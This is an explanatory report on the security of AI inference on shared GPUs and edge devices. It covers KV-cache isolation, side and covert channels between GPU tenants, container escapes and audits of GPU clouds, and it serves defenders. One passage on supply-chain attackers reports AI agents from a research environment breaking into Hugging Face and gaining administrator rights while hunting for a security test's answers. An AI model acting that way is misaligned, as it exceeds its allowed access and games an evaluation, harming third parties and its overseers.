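# Securing AI inference on shared accelerators and at the edge

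## How inference is served and who could attack it

AI inference means running a trained model on new input to produce an output, such as the answer to a question or a label for an image. It happens every time somebody uses the model, whereas training happens once, with occasional updates. Inference mostly runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

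A server GPU is expensive and one user rarely keeps it busy, so providers place many customers on the same hardware. Each customer or user who shares this infrastructure is called a tenant, and other tenants may be hostile. Models also run outside data centres, on phones, cameras, vehicles and small servers in shops or factories. Engineers call this edge inference. An edge device may have no other tenants, but anyone who gets hold of it can try to take it apart.

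### The path of a request

Suppose a lawyer sends a chatbot a question about a confidential contract. The prompt travels over an encrypted connection to the provider's gateway, software that authenticates requests and routes them to one or more models. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across clusters of machines, has an official extension for this routing. In this setup, the gateway selects a pool of servers that run the right model and forwards the request's details to an endpoint picker. The picker compares metrics that the servers publish, which can include the contents of their caches, and returns the address of the best server. Commercial gateways add access controls to this step. Google Cloud's *About GKE Inference Gateway powered by llm-d* describes API security, rate limits and quotas that a separate management product provides.

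The serving engine sits behind the gateway. It loads the model, schedules requests and returns the output. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. In *Inside vLLM*, Gordic describes how vLLM handles a request. The engine converts the prompt into tokens, the word fragments the model works with, and puts the request in a waiting queue. It then runs in a loop. At each step, the scheduler selects a set of requests, the GPU runs the model on all of them together, and the engine adds a new token to each answer and checks whether the answer is complete.

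The GPU starts each request with prefill, in which the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and computes a key and a value, each a list of numbers, for every token at every layer. Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, uses these keys and values again for every later token, so the engine stores them in GPU memory in the KV cache. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer, and decoding generates the rest one at a time. Each decoding step processes the newest token, reads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens and produces the next token.

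Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory speed limits decoding because the GPU has to load all the model weights, the learned numbers that define the model, to produce one token per request. Loading the weights once for fifty requests takes little more time than loading them for one, so servers batch requests. Under continuous batching, new requests can join at any step. Gordic explains that vLLM lays all the requests end to end as one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to confine each request's attention to its own tokens.

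The KV cache needs similar bookkeeping. vLLM divides it into blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. A table records which blocks belong to which request. A 2,000-token prompt takes up about 260 MB in a 32-layer model with eight key-value heads of size 128, at two bytes per number.

A lawyer's contract and a stranger's homework can sit in the same GPU memory and the same batch, separated only by an index. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) tested what happens when that index fails, using a known flaw in an older version of vLLM to make the block lookup always return the first request's blocks. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting containing their own name, and both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!" Ordinary memory protection did not prevent this because the GPU ran only legitimate code, on addresses that the compromised engine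 supplied.

Users mostly notice the wait. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides a request into scheduling, prefill and decoding. TTFT covers the first two, so it grows with the load on the server and the length of the prompt. Most engines can shorten it through prefix caching, which reuses the KV cache when a new request begins with the same tokens as a recent one. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured a TTFT of 149.6 milliseconds for a prompt with a fresh 2,119-token prefix and 32.8 milliseconds once the prefix was in the cache. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes repeated prefill as the largest avoidable overhead in workloads where many requests begin with the same text. Operators therefore have a strong reason to share the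 cache widely, even though a tenant can detect the sharing by timing responses.

Finally, the engine turns the new tokens into text and sends it through the gateway to the user, usually piece by piece as the model generates it.

If a model's weights do not fit on one GPU, the operator splits the model across several GPUs in a server and, if necessary, across several servers. Some operators also run prefill and decoding on separate machines and send the KV cache from one to the other. Data derived from the prompt then crosses a network inside the data centre, past the point where the user's encrypted connection ends.

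### The hardware and software beneath

During serving, the CPU mainly schedules work, and most of the users' data sits in GPU memory, which is mainly of two types. Big server GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips placed next to the processor. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, and one rack holds 72 of these GPUs. GDDR memory sits in separate chips on the card and is typical of workstations, but some servers use it too. NVIDIA sells its RTX PRO 6000, with 96 GB of GDDR7, in both workstation and server editions. According to NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge*, an operator can divide the server card into as many as four instances through Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a hardware feature that gives each instance its own compute and memory. A cloud customer therefore cannot assume that a GPU uses HBM, and the type of memory matters for some attacks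 on it.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA GPUs keep programs apart. A customer's code runs with the lowest privileges and sees only its own virtual addresses. The driver, which runs on the CPU in the operating system's privileged core (the kernel), sets up the page tables that map those addresses to physical memory. A small processor inside the GPU runs trusted firmware for initialisation and resource management. Programs can take turns on the whole GPU (time-slicing) or run on it at the same time. Either way, anyone who gains the driver's privileges can read or change the memory of every program on the chip.

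Above the driver, operators wrap each customer's software in a container, a virtual machine or both. A container packages a program with its libraries but relies on the host's kernel. A virtual machine isolates customers more strongly because it runs its own operating system, and a layer called the hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) examined 25 GPU cloud companies in depth. At several of them, a test program escaped from its container and gained full administrator (root) rights on the machine underneath. That machine was itself virtual, which left a further boundary that the testers did not try to break.

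A server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system, even when the server is shut down, according to an alert about badly secured BMCs from CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency. NVIDIA says administrators can use it to replace firmware and change how the server starts. Many AI servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Cloud companies often run firewalls and the rules that separate tenants on the DPU, where customers can't access them if the company has configured it well.

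The cluster network consists of a frontend network, which connects these servers to the internet, and a faster backend network, which carries traffic between the GPU servers.

How much of this a tenant shares depends on what the tenant buys.

| Layer | Tenants who may share it |
|---|---|
| Gateway, serving engine and KV cache | Users who send requests to the same service |
| GPU and its driver | Users of one engine; customers who rent part of a GPU |
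| Host operating system | Customers whose containers run on the same server |
| Hypervisor and server hardware | Customers whose virtual machines run on the same server |
| BMC, DPU and their firmware | Customers on the same server, including those who rent it one after another |
| Cluster network, storage and monitoring | Potentially every customer in the cluster |

These arrangements nest, and the person at the top may have no idea what lies below. On one badly configured cluster, Nanos and colleagues found that a neighbouring tenant was itself a prominent inference provider, which sold access to open models to the public. Its users had agreed to share with each other, at most. In practice their data was exposed to every other customer of the company from which the provider rented its GPUs. (The cloud company has since fixed the configuration.)

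### Inference at the edge

A model on a phone may serve only one person, so the cache holds nobody else's prompts, and attacks that depend on a malicious user sharing the hardware mostly don't apply. But the attacker may be the user, a thief, or whoever buys the device second-hand, and the developer can't physically keep that person away from the device that holds the model.

*SecureInfer* (2025) describes one version of this threat for phones, home hubs and embedded AI modules. Its attacker has an ordinary user's access to the device, queries the model repeatedly and tries to reconstruct the weights or train a close copy. A stronger attacker with physical possession of the device can also remove the storage, connect instruments to the memory or reinstall old software with known flaws, and can spend months doing so. Small edge servers can be exposed to both attacks from other tenants and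 physical tampering, as when several tenants share a server in a shop's back room that a visitor can reach.

### What needs protection

The obvious assets to protect are prompts, answers, and everything the engine derives from them, including the KV cache. This data can leak even without a skilled attacker. Shi and colleagues recount that in 2023 a caching bug let some ChatGPT users see other users' chat titles and histories, and that OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

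A provider may want to hide its model weights from users, whose prompts also need protection from the provider. *SpliTEE* (2026) states both aims. Ordinary remote hosting does much to protect the weights because users receive only output, although a determined user can still try to infer the model from many answers. It does nothing to hide prompts from the provider.

The correctness of output is easier to overlook. Shi and colleagues do not try to protect it because they assume users can detect badly degraded answers, which seems optimistic. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) considers a tenant who corrupts a cached block that many requests share, which changes other tenants' answers without a visible error. The risk is greater when software acts on the answer, because a coding agent that runs any command a model returns will also run commands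 inserted by an intruder.

The last asset is availability. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attacker with only public API access who sends synchronized long requests that crowd the shared KV memory and slow down other users. The attack relies on vLLM's default settings, which impose no memory quota per tenant. Quotas and fairer queues weaken it.

### Five attackers

An attacker may be another tenant who misuses a legitimate account. Such tenants differ widely in what they can do, so a defence against one may not stop another. Addagada's adversarial tenant can only send requests and time the replies. The attacker in *BlockJack* (2026) runs unprivileged software on the same physical machine as the victim's service and tries to flip bits in memory. Lin and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this second kind on a workstation GPU. One user's ordinary program gained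 access to other programs' GPU memory through Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory.

Timing replies exploits a side channel, which is a leak of information through timing, power use, traffic size or another by-product of computation. The victim does nothing unusual and does not know about the leak. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to pass data across a boundary meant to separate them. A prefix cache could be used for either. A spy could submit a guess at a stranger's prompt and time the reply to learn whether that text is cached. A malicious program inside a bank could send an agreed phrase to signal a one and send nothing to signal a zero, while a partner outside submits the same phrase and works out each bit from the reply time. Defenders have to treat the two differently because a covert sender can choose a signal that survives the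 noise.

A network observer can watch traffic without an account on the service. Inside a cluster, the observer may be able to read the traffic directly. vLLM's *Security* documentation warns that all communication between its servers, including KV cache transfers, is insecure by default and should run on an isolated network. On the public internet, encryption hides the content, but the observer still sees the size and timing of each packet.

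A malicious or compromised supplier reaches the service through something the operator installs, such as a model file, a software package, firmware or a chip. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's research environment broke into Hugging Face, the best-known public library of models and datasets. Nanos and colleagues report that the agents gained administrator rights on several of its clusters. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a security test. An intruder with similar access and a different goal could have tried to tamper with files that thousands of companies download.

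The infrastructure operator runs the machines, so it already has access that other attackers would have to steal. This attacker may be the company itself, a dishonest employee or an outsider with an employee's credentials. Shi and colleagues give the example of an administrator at an outsourced AI service who reads users' data from memory to use for training. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single key belonging to the provider gave full rights on every server. Some research assumes a less hostile operator. *SpliTEE* assumes that the provider can see everything on the GPU but carries out every computation faithfully, so a design that is safe under that assumption may fail against an operator who tampers with the computation. The main defence is trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas meant to keep code and data from the machine's operator.

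An attacker with physical access to the hardware can use techniques such as the cold-boot attack, an old method that involves cutting the power and reading the data left in the memory chips before it fades. In a data centre, this attacker is likely to be a technician, so the threat overlaps with that of the operator. At the edge, the two threats are separate, because a thief who pulls an AI camera off a wall has the whole machine without needing a password or an account.

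## Choosing how tenants share a GPU

A GPU operator must decide which hardware to reserve for each tenant. The options range from having tenants take turns on a whole GPU to renting each one a complete server. Stronger separation usually leaves more hardware idle.

NVIDIA GPUs use time-slicing by default. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes how a scheduler on the GPU activates one program at a time and moves through the queue in rounds. Each program has the whole chip during its slice, even if it needs only a tenth of the chip's capacity. Multi-Process Service (MPS) reduces this waste by letting several programs run at once under a common server process. NVIDIA designed MPS for programs that cooperate, and a fatal fault in one can bring down the others.

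MIG divides the chip itself. Each instance receives its own processing cores, memory channels and part of the L2 cache, the large cache that all cores on the GPU would otherwise share (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026, *Behind Bars*). The portions are fixed, so a busy instance can't use an idle one's share. An 80 GB H100 supports at most seven instances. The smallest have about 10 GB of memory each, which is too little for a model with eight billion parameters at two bytes per parameter.

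NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) gives each virtual machine what looks like its own card. According to *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026), vGPU splits the memory into fixed partitions but normally lets the virtual machines take turns on the cores. An ordinary virtual GPU therefore divides less of the chip than MIG does, although each tenant gets a separate operating system and GPU driver. On some cards, operators can combine the two by giving each virtual machine a MIG instance.

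| Mode | What each tenant gets | What tenants still share | Cost in utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Turns on the whole GPU | Caches, memory hardware, driver | Small programs waste most of their slice |
| MPS | A process that runs alongside the others | Cores, caches, memory hardware, driver, some faults | Lowest of all the modes |
| MIG | Fixed cores, L2 cache and memory | Connection to the CPU, some chip-wide functions, often the driver | Idle instances can't lend capacity |
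| Virtual GPU | A virtual machine, a driver and fixed memory, with turns on the cores | Cores, some caches, the host's vGPU manager | Idle tenants keep their memory |
| Whole GPU | All cores and memory on the card | Host memory, sometimes links between GPUs | The GPU is idle whenever its tenant is |
| Whole server | All GPUs, processors and host memory | Cluster network and management systems | Several GPUs may be idle at once |

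These overheads vary with the workload. An operator can measure them by replaying a day of its own traffic under each mode.

### How contention leaks information

When two tenants need the same piece of hardware, one of them has to wait. This is called contention, and it causes most leaks between GPU tenants. A spy repeats a trivial task and times each run, and the slower runs suggest when its neighbour is using the same hardware. Memory protection doesn't stop this because the spy never accesses the neighbour's memory.

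Some contention leaves traces after the neighbour has finished. A cache has limited room, so the neighbour's data pushes out some of the spy's, and the spy's next access to that data takes longer. Taking turns therefore does not remove the problem. Virtual GPUs never run at the same time, so Jin and colleagues could not use a channel that needs both tenants to be running. They chose a structure that keeps its contents between turns.

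Most of the attacks below work in two stages. The attacker first runs a list of known models or websites, records the delays each one causes and trains a classifier on them. It then records a victim's delays and uses the classifier to find the best match. Even 94% accuracy on a list of 20 models doesn't show how well the attack would work on a real victim, who may be running something that isn't on the list. The attacker also has to be on the same hardware as the victim, and these studies mostly assume that it already is.

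### Leaks between tenants who take turns

Kim and colleagues found that the schedule can leak information. Their spy program runs an empty loop that lasts slightly longer than one time slice. The GPU has to interrupt the loop, run the neighbour's work and then finish the loop, so the measured time includes the neighbour's turn. The loop uses almost no memory, so dividing up the caches would not help.

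The team tested three generations of NVIDIA GPUs (Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace). The spy identified which of 20 neural networks a neighbour was training with an average F1 score of 94.4%. F1 combines missed and mistaken identifications into one figure, and 100% is perfect. The spy also identified which of 200 websites the Chrome browser was displaying about 93% of the time. MPS gave no protection, as accuracy on websites was 93.6% with it and 92.1% without it. Noise from other programs helped more, lowering the F1 score for neural networks to 85.9% with a fixed number of background programs and to as low as 50.2% when the number varied widely. Inference produces different patterns from training, so these figures can't be applied to a chatbot service.

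Jin and colleagues attacked virtual GPUs through the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a cache of recent translations from virtual to physical memory addresses. The virtual machines have separate memory but share a TLB. The attacker's virtual machine fills the TLB with its own entries, waits until the other has had its turn on the GPU, and checks which entries are gone.

The researchers used an NVIDIA A10 in their own server and copied the settings of a Microsoft Azure product that gives each virtual machine a third of the card. From one virtual machine, they identified which of 100 websites a neighbour was visiting with 91% accuracy. They also located a hidden opponent in the game Counter-Strike 2 on all four maps they tried. They did not attack a language model, but GPUs are often shared this way to run virtual desktops, where people read private material.

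NVIDIA decided that the TLB leak was not a bug, though it told the researchers that newer GPUs will isolate the TLB better. On existing cards, emptying the TLB after every turn would fully fix the leak, but only NVIDIA can add this to its closed software. Jin and colleagues expect it to be slow because each tenant would have to rebuild its entries every few milliseconds. A tenant can make the leaked pattern less clear by accessing random addresses during sensitive work.

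Operators control the scheduling policy. The default, which Azure and another cloud company, Vultr, appeared to use, lets the length of a turn vary with demand. Two alternatives give each tenant a set share, and Jin and colleagues measured turns of almost constant length under both. Constant turns should leave an attack like TIMESLICE-SANDWICH with little to measure, but they leave the GPU idle some of the time and would not protect the TLB.

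### Leaks between MIG instances

MIG blocks the usual cache attacks. Gu and colleagues could not push another instance's data out of the L2 cache with ordinary reads and writes. But MIG has never divided every GPU resource. Earlier researchers found that it left the TLB shared on Ampere GPUs, though NVIDIA says it fixed this in the next generation, Hopper. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found further channels between instances, including one that uses changes in the GPU's memory frequency.

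*Behind Bars* describes another leak, this one through the divided L2 cache itself. The leak comes from memory barriers, instructions that make a program finish its earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. On an H100, a barrier in one instance delays certain reads in another. The GPU also issues barriers whenever a program launches a new routine, which language models do constantly. A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, launched about 19,000 routines. The delay is only about 0.7%, but it is consistent enough for a spy to track the timing of the model's work.

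The researchers used this rhythm to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%. They could also tell prefill from decoding. For GPT-Neo, they inferred the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens 97.4% of the time. Two cooperating programs could use the same effect as a covert channel with a capacity of about 1,570 bits per second.

The length attack assumes that the model handles one request at a time. When an engine batches requests, the spy sees several answers finish but can't tell whose they are. The attack therefore reveals much less about individual users of a busy public service than about the user of a private assistant with its own instance. Gu and colleagues point out that the models people run on MIG tend to be lightly used.

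The risk also depends on the GPU's generation. The attack on inference worked on the H200 but not on the older A100 and A30, where launching a routine doesn't trigger the barriers. Cooperating programs could still communicate on those older cards. NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate MIG instances more strongly, which weakens the signal. On Hopper GPUs such as the H200, a tenant could rent a second instance and issue random barriers from it as a decoy, but that instance could have done useful work instead. The tenant could also rewrite its software to use fewer, longer routines, but this takes a lot of engineering.

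NVIDIA also plans to use MIG to separate tenants in confidential computing, so a leak between instances would affect customers who have paid for stronger isolation than usual.

### PAGE404 on Grace Hopper

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies NVIDIA's GH200 Grace Hopper, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. Programs on the GPU can use the CPU's memory directly, but this is slower than using the GPU's own. The hardware therefore counts how often the GPU accesses each region of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, the hardware alerts the driver, which moves the most recently used 64 KB page in that region to GPU memory.

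The GPU has only 256 of these access counters, in eight groups of 32, and each covers a 2 MB region. If a program accesses a region that has no counter, the hardware may reassign another region's counter, and that region's count is then lost.

MIG instances share the counters that track page accesses. To test this, the researchers had a process in one instance access a page until it was two accesses short of the migration threshold. A process in another instance then accessed several hundred other pages. When the first process made the remaining two accesses, its page usually did not migrate, because the count had been lost. The result was the same with MIG off.

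Two cooperating programs can turn this into a covert channel:

1. The receiver accesses a page almost 256 times and pauses.
2. To send a one, the sender accesses enough other regions to take over the receiver's counter. To send a zero, it does nothing.
3. The receiver makes the remaining accesses. If the page moves, the bit is a zero, and if it stays, the bit is a one.

The channel carried 8,500 bits per second between MIG instances with an error rate of 1.5%. Using two groups of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%. At 8,500 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds to send, while 10 GB of model weights would take more than three months. The channel therefore threatens keys, passwords and prompts, provided the attacker has already placed a malicious program in the victim's instance.

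A spy without an accomplice can use the driver, which the instances also share. The driver takes longer to move a page when it is busy with another tenant, so the spy repeatedly triggers moves and records the delays. A classifier trained on these delays identified which of 20 mostly small language models the other tenant was running, with an F1 score of 93.7%. When trained on a machine at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested on one at Lambda, a commercial cloud, the classifier was right 72% of the time.

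They also estimated how much text the model had processed. They ran 20 short prompts on Google's Gemma 3 1B, learned how the running time grew with the number of tokens, and looked in the spy's recording for a burst of activity that marked the end of a run. On recordings set aside for testing, the estimate was off by 4.6 tokens on average.

This estimate counts the answer as well as the prompt, though the paper's abstract calls it an estimate of prompt length. The prompts were 8 to 18 tokens long and the answers 9 to 128, so the estimate mostly reflects the answer. The test used one small model that handled one request at a time. The burst at the end seems to come from the program shutting down. A serving engine keeps running between requests, so an attacker on a real service would need some other sign that an answer had finished.

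NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It replied that the leak is coarse and that tenants who distrust one another don't share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attacks don't need a shared NVLink connection, and that activity in a shared driver can cause measurable delays without one.

The side channel leaks only coarse information, such as the name of a model and a rough length, but the covert channel can carry any text. Operators can't fix either problem themselves, because the fix requires separate counters and a separate driver for each instance. Virtual GPUs would provide separate drivers, but NVIDIA doesn't support them on Arm processors like the one in the GH200. Tenants on a GH200 instead run in containers that share a driver, and a program that escapes its container could read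 other tenants' data without a side channel. For now, tenants who may be hostile to one another should not share a GH200.

### Leaks between whole GPUs

A tenant with a whole GPU does not share the chip, but NVLink may connect it to other tenants' GPUs in the same server. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) reports two leaks in this connection. Traffic from one program slows down another's, and performance counters that ordinary users can read include other users' traffic.

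The tests used P100 GPUs in a local server and V100 GPUs rented from Google. Through contention alone, two cooperating programs exchanged about 70,000 bits per second with an error rate of 4.8%. A spy on the Google machine also identified which of 18 applications a neighbour was running. With timing alone, its F1 score was 96.8% when two GPUs were in use and 73.4% with eight. Using the counters as well raised these scores to 97.8% and 85.4%.

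*NVBleed* also reports a leak between virtual machines on Google's cloud. The researchers rented one machine with four GPUs, created two virtual machines inside it and gave each two GPUs. One virtual machine acted as the spy and installed an older driver that allowed access to the counters. It then identified, with an F1 score of 88.6%, which of 50 cartoon characters the other was rendering, even though the two never communicated. This is good evidence that an unused link between two tenants' GPUs can leak, but because the researchers set up both virtual machines themselves, it doesn't show that Google places different customers on linked GPUs.

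The V100 dates from 2017, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that newer links are so fast that a spy would struggle to congest them. Operators should still not leave an NVLink connection between different tenants' GPUs. Blocking the counters is a weaker defence. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the character test within one virtual machine using only timing, the F1 score was still above 83%.

GPUs without NVLink still share the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a spy program on one GPU that timed its own reads from this memory while a language model on another GPU wrote data there. The reads stayed slow while the model generated an answer. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the program's estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the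 true lengths. Some models give much shorter replies when they refuse a request. For these models, the program could detect refusals with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on normal answers) of up to 95.5%.

This attack works only when the model steadily writes to main memory, for example because it doesn't fit on the GPU. Song and colleagues also tested vLLM with LMCache, which stores the KV cache outside the GPU, where the data moved in bursts and the leak was too weak to use. Even in favourable conditions, the attack failed on about a third of the victim's processes.

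The defence is to place tenants on different memory controllers, the circuits that connect a processor to its memory. A neighbour on the same controller delayed the spy's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds, while one on a different controller changed their timing by less than a nanosecond. On a server with two processors, an operator can give each tenant one processor and the GPUs attached to it.

### Identifying a workload and reading its content

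These side channels identify the model, the website or the length of a reply, but none recovers any words of a prompt or an answer. That can be harmless, but a refusal suggests that somebody asked for something forbidden, and identifying a specialised medical model reveals something about its users. Some services also choose a model according to the question, so identifying the model reveals something about the question.

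Other leaks do expose content. The best known is LeftoverLocals, which Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits published in January 2024. Many GPUs have a small, fast local memory where programs keep the data they are working on. Some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, an attacker could collect about 181 MB during one query to a seven-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the answer with high accuracy.

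LeftoverLocals affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers did not find it on NVIDIA, Intel or Arm GPUs. Apple fixed it in its A17 and M3 chips, Imagination and Qualcomm released patches, and AMD announced a protective mode that administrators have to switch on. Some older devices were still vulnerable when the researchers published. The flaw is therefore of little concern for an up-to-date NVIDIA server, but it may still affect old phones and laptops, and AMD servers whose administrators never enabled the protective mode.

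An operator can check for this kind of leak on any GPU. One test account fills the memory with a recognisable pattern and exits, then a second account searches for that pattern. The operator should test both main and local GPU memory, and repeat the test after each driver update. The test matters even when each customer gets a whole GPU, since one customer often follows another on the same card.

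Contention can also expose the content of prompts and answers. *SparLeak* (2026) targets sparse attention, which reduces computation by using only some of the earlier tokens. Which tokens are used depends on the text, and so do the model's memory accesses. An attacker can use traces of these accesses to infer attributes of the prompt and reconstruct tokens of the answer. The attacker trains on recordings made in advance and needs no access to the victim's model, prompts or answers during the attack. The attack kept more than 90% of its effectiveness with realistic noise and after changes to the model. One countermeasure weakened it but also made the model's output worse. Operators who turn on sparse attention to save money should therefore assume that neighbours may learn more than the name of the model.

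### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on whether the tenants trust one another and how much harm a leak would do. The table gives the minimum separation that the evidence supports.

| Tenants | What a leak would expose | Minimum separation |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that may already see one another's data | Nothing new | Time-slicing or MPS |
| Strangers | Which model a tenant runs, and when, with little harm | MIG or a virtual GPU, with a virtual machine for each tenant |
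| Strangers | Confidential prompts, answers or model weights | A whole GPU, with no NVLink connection to other tenants and a separate memory controller |
| Strangers, where a tenant may be running malicious software | Keys or other short secrets that a covert channel could carry | A whole server |

When unrelated tenants share a GPU through MIG, Blackwell is a better choice than Hopper, although the case for it depends on NVIDIA's own claims. Gu et al., Jin et al. and Nazaraliyev et al. have all published code for their attacks, so an operator can try the attacks between two test accounts before promising customers that their instances are isolated. Cards with GDDR memory need extra caution in any shared mode because Rowhammer may let one tenant alter another's data.

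The rule applies to whoever controls the software on the GPU. If a law firm rents GPU capacity to run its own model on clients' contracts, it should rent the whole GPU. If it sends the contracts to a public chatbot, the provider is the GPU's tenant, and the firm should ask whether anyone other than the provider can run code on the same server.

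## Separating tenants across hosts, networks and management systems

A tenant who rents a whole server does not share its GPUs, but the server still connects to networks, storage and management systems that other customers use. Renting the whole server can even give a tenant more power over these systems, because providers often grant root access, which includes direct control of the network cards. Providers therefore have to assume that some tenants will send any traffic the hardware allows.

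### How SemiAnalysis tested 25 providers

The broadest public evidence on these boundaries comes from tests of GPU clouds by Nanos and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Between April and July 2026, they examined 32 clusters from 25 providers, mainly neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs). They worked as ordinary customers, comparing the installed software with the minimum versions in vendors' security bulletins and checking how the provider had configured each cluster. They also interviewed providers and their customers about the design. They looked only for publicly known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years.

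The testers told every provider what they had found and allowed 90 days for a fix. Every provider met the deadline, and either the provider confirmed the fix in writing or the testers checked it themselves.

Nanos and colleagues do not name the providers that had serious faults. This makes it harder for attackers to pick targets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the findings and customers from knowing whether their provider was affected.

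SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells research on the industry and rates GPU clouds under the name ClusterMAX, and the article promotes the next edition of the ratings. vCluster, which sells software for dividing Kubernetes clusters between tenants, tells providers that their scores are coming up in sales conversations. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that client payments do not affect the ratings. The technical findings require less trust in the firm than the ratings do, because they concern known flaws and the providers had a chance to dispute the findings.

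The SemiAnalysis article is good evidence of what goes wrong in commercial clouds, but it does not show how common those faults are. Its 25 providers were the ones that gave SemiAnalysis a cluster, not a random sample. A provider that wanted a good rating could have prepared its cluster with unusual care, while one in a hurry could have made more mistakes than usual. One provider blamed a missing security key on the rush to supply the test machines. The article also describes most faults through individual cases, without counting the providers that had them.

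### Containers and virtual machines

Many providers let customers run their own container images on shared machines. These containers depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to connect them to the GPU and its driver. *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a serious flaw in the toolkit (CVE-2025-23266).

Before a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host. The helper accepted some settings from the container image, which the customer supplies. A malicious image could use those settings to make the helper load the customer's code, which would then run as root outside the container. The flaw affected every version up to 1.17.7. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 by keeping the dangerous settings from reaching the helper, and published a way for operators who could not upgrade immediately to turn the helper off.

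The attack arrives inside a container image, so a firewall does not help. Wiz advises operators to start by patching hosts that run untrusted or public images. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record of the flaw, includes a July 2025 assessment by CISA that lists no known exploitation but rates the potential impact as total.

A year later, Nanos and colleagues could still use this flaw to escape from containers at several providers. The escapes ended inside a virtual machine, so an attacker would have needed another flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach other virtual machines on the server. This protects customers from each other only if each virtual machine holds a single customer's containers, because an escape exposes every container in the virtual machine.

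Wiz's researchers had already found a similar flaw in the toolkit in 2024 and worked with two affected cloud companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean, to fix it. After that case, *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) concluded that containers should never be the only barrier. Nanos and colleagues say the same of virtual machines, though they consider them a smaller risk. Their summary of the tests mentions breakouts from both virtual machines and containers, but they describe none in detail.

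Outdated software was common even where the design was sound. In an audit, one low-rated provider failed all four version checks, which covered NVIDIA's CUDA software, two container programs (runc and Docker) and network card firmware. Microsoft's Azure, one of the higher-rated providers, passed the checks on runc and the Container Toolkit in its Kubernetes service but ran an outdated NVIDIA driver. Only a handful of the providers had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, which gives attackers weeks to exploit a published flaw. Nanos and colleagues advise providers to join an NVIDIA programme that gives members advance notice of flaws under embargo.

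### Kubernetes control planes and shared nodes

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods on machines called nodes. A control plane receives instructions, chooses a node for each pod and stores the state of the cluster. On each node, an agent called the kubelet starts the pods and reports on them.

The cheapest way to host several tenants is to give each one a namespace, a named section of a single cluster. Namespaces limit which Kubernetes records a tenant can see and change. Pods from different tenants can still run on the same node, and they can connect to one another unless a network policy forbids it. A safer policy blocks all connections by default and allows only the necessary ones.

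In the most serious case in the SemiAnalysis tests, the provider used a design of this kind. It ran vCluster's open-source software, which gives each tenant a separate control plane, but chose the mode in which tenants share nodes. As ordinary customers, the testers could see other tenants' namespace names, node labels and details of the physical hosts. The provider was evidently moving machines between customers without reinstalling them, so the testers looked further.

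They found that the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the component that manages GPU drivers on every node. The policy that should have blocked connections by default did not work correctly. Every node's kubelet also had a public internet address.

These faults were worse in combination. A kubelet can run commands in the containers on its node, so anyone whose commands it accepts can control every tenant's containers there. Old software has known flaws that an attacker can try, and without a working network policy, little stops one tenant's pod from connecting to another's. The testers identified three possible routes to stealing other tenants' credentials and running code in their workloads (remote code execution). They built one in an afternoon and used it against a second tenant account of their own. They do not say which route they chose.

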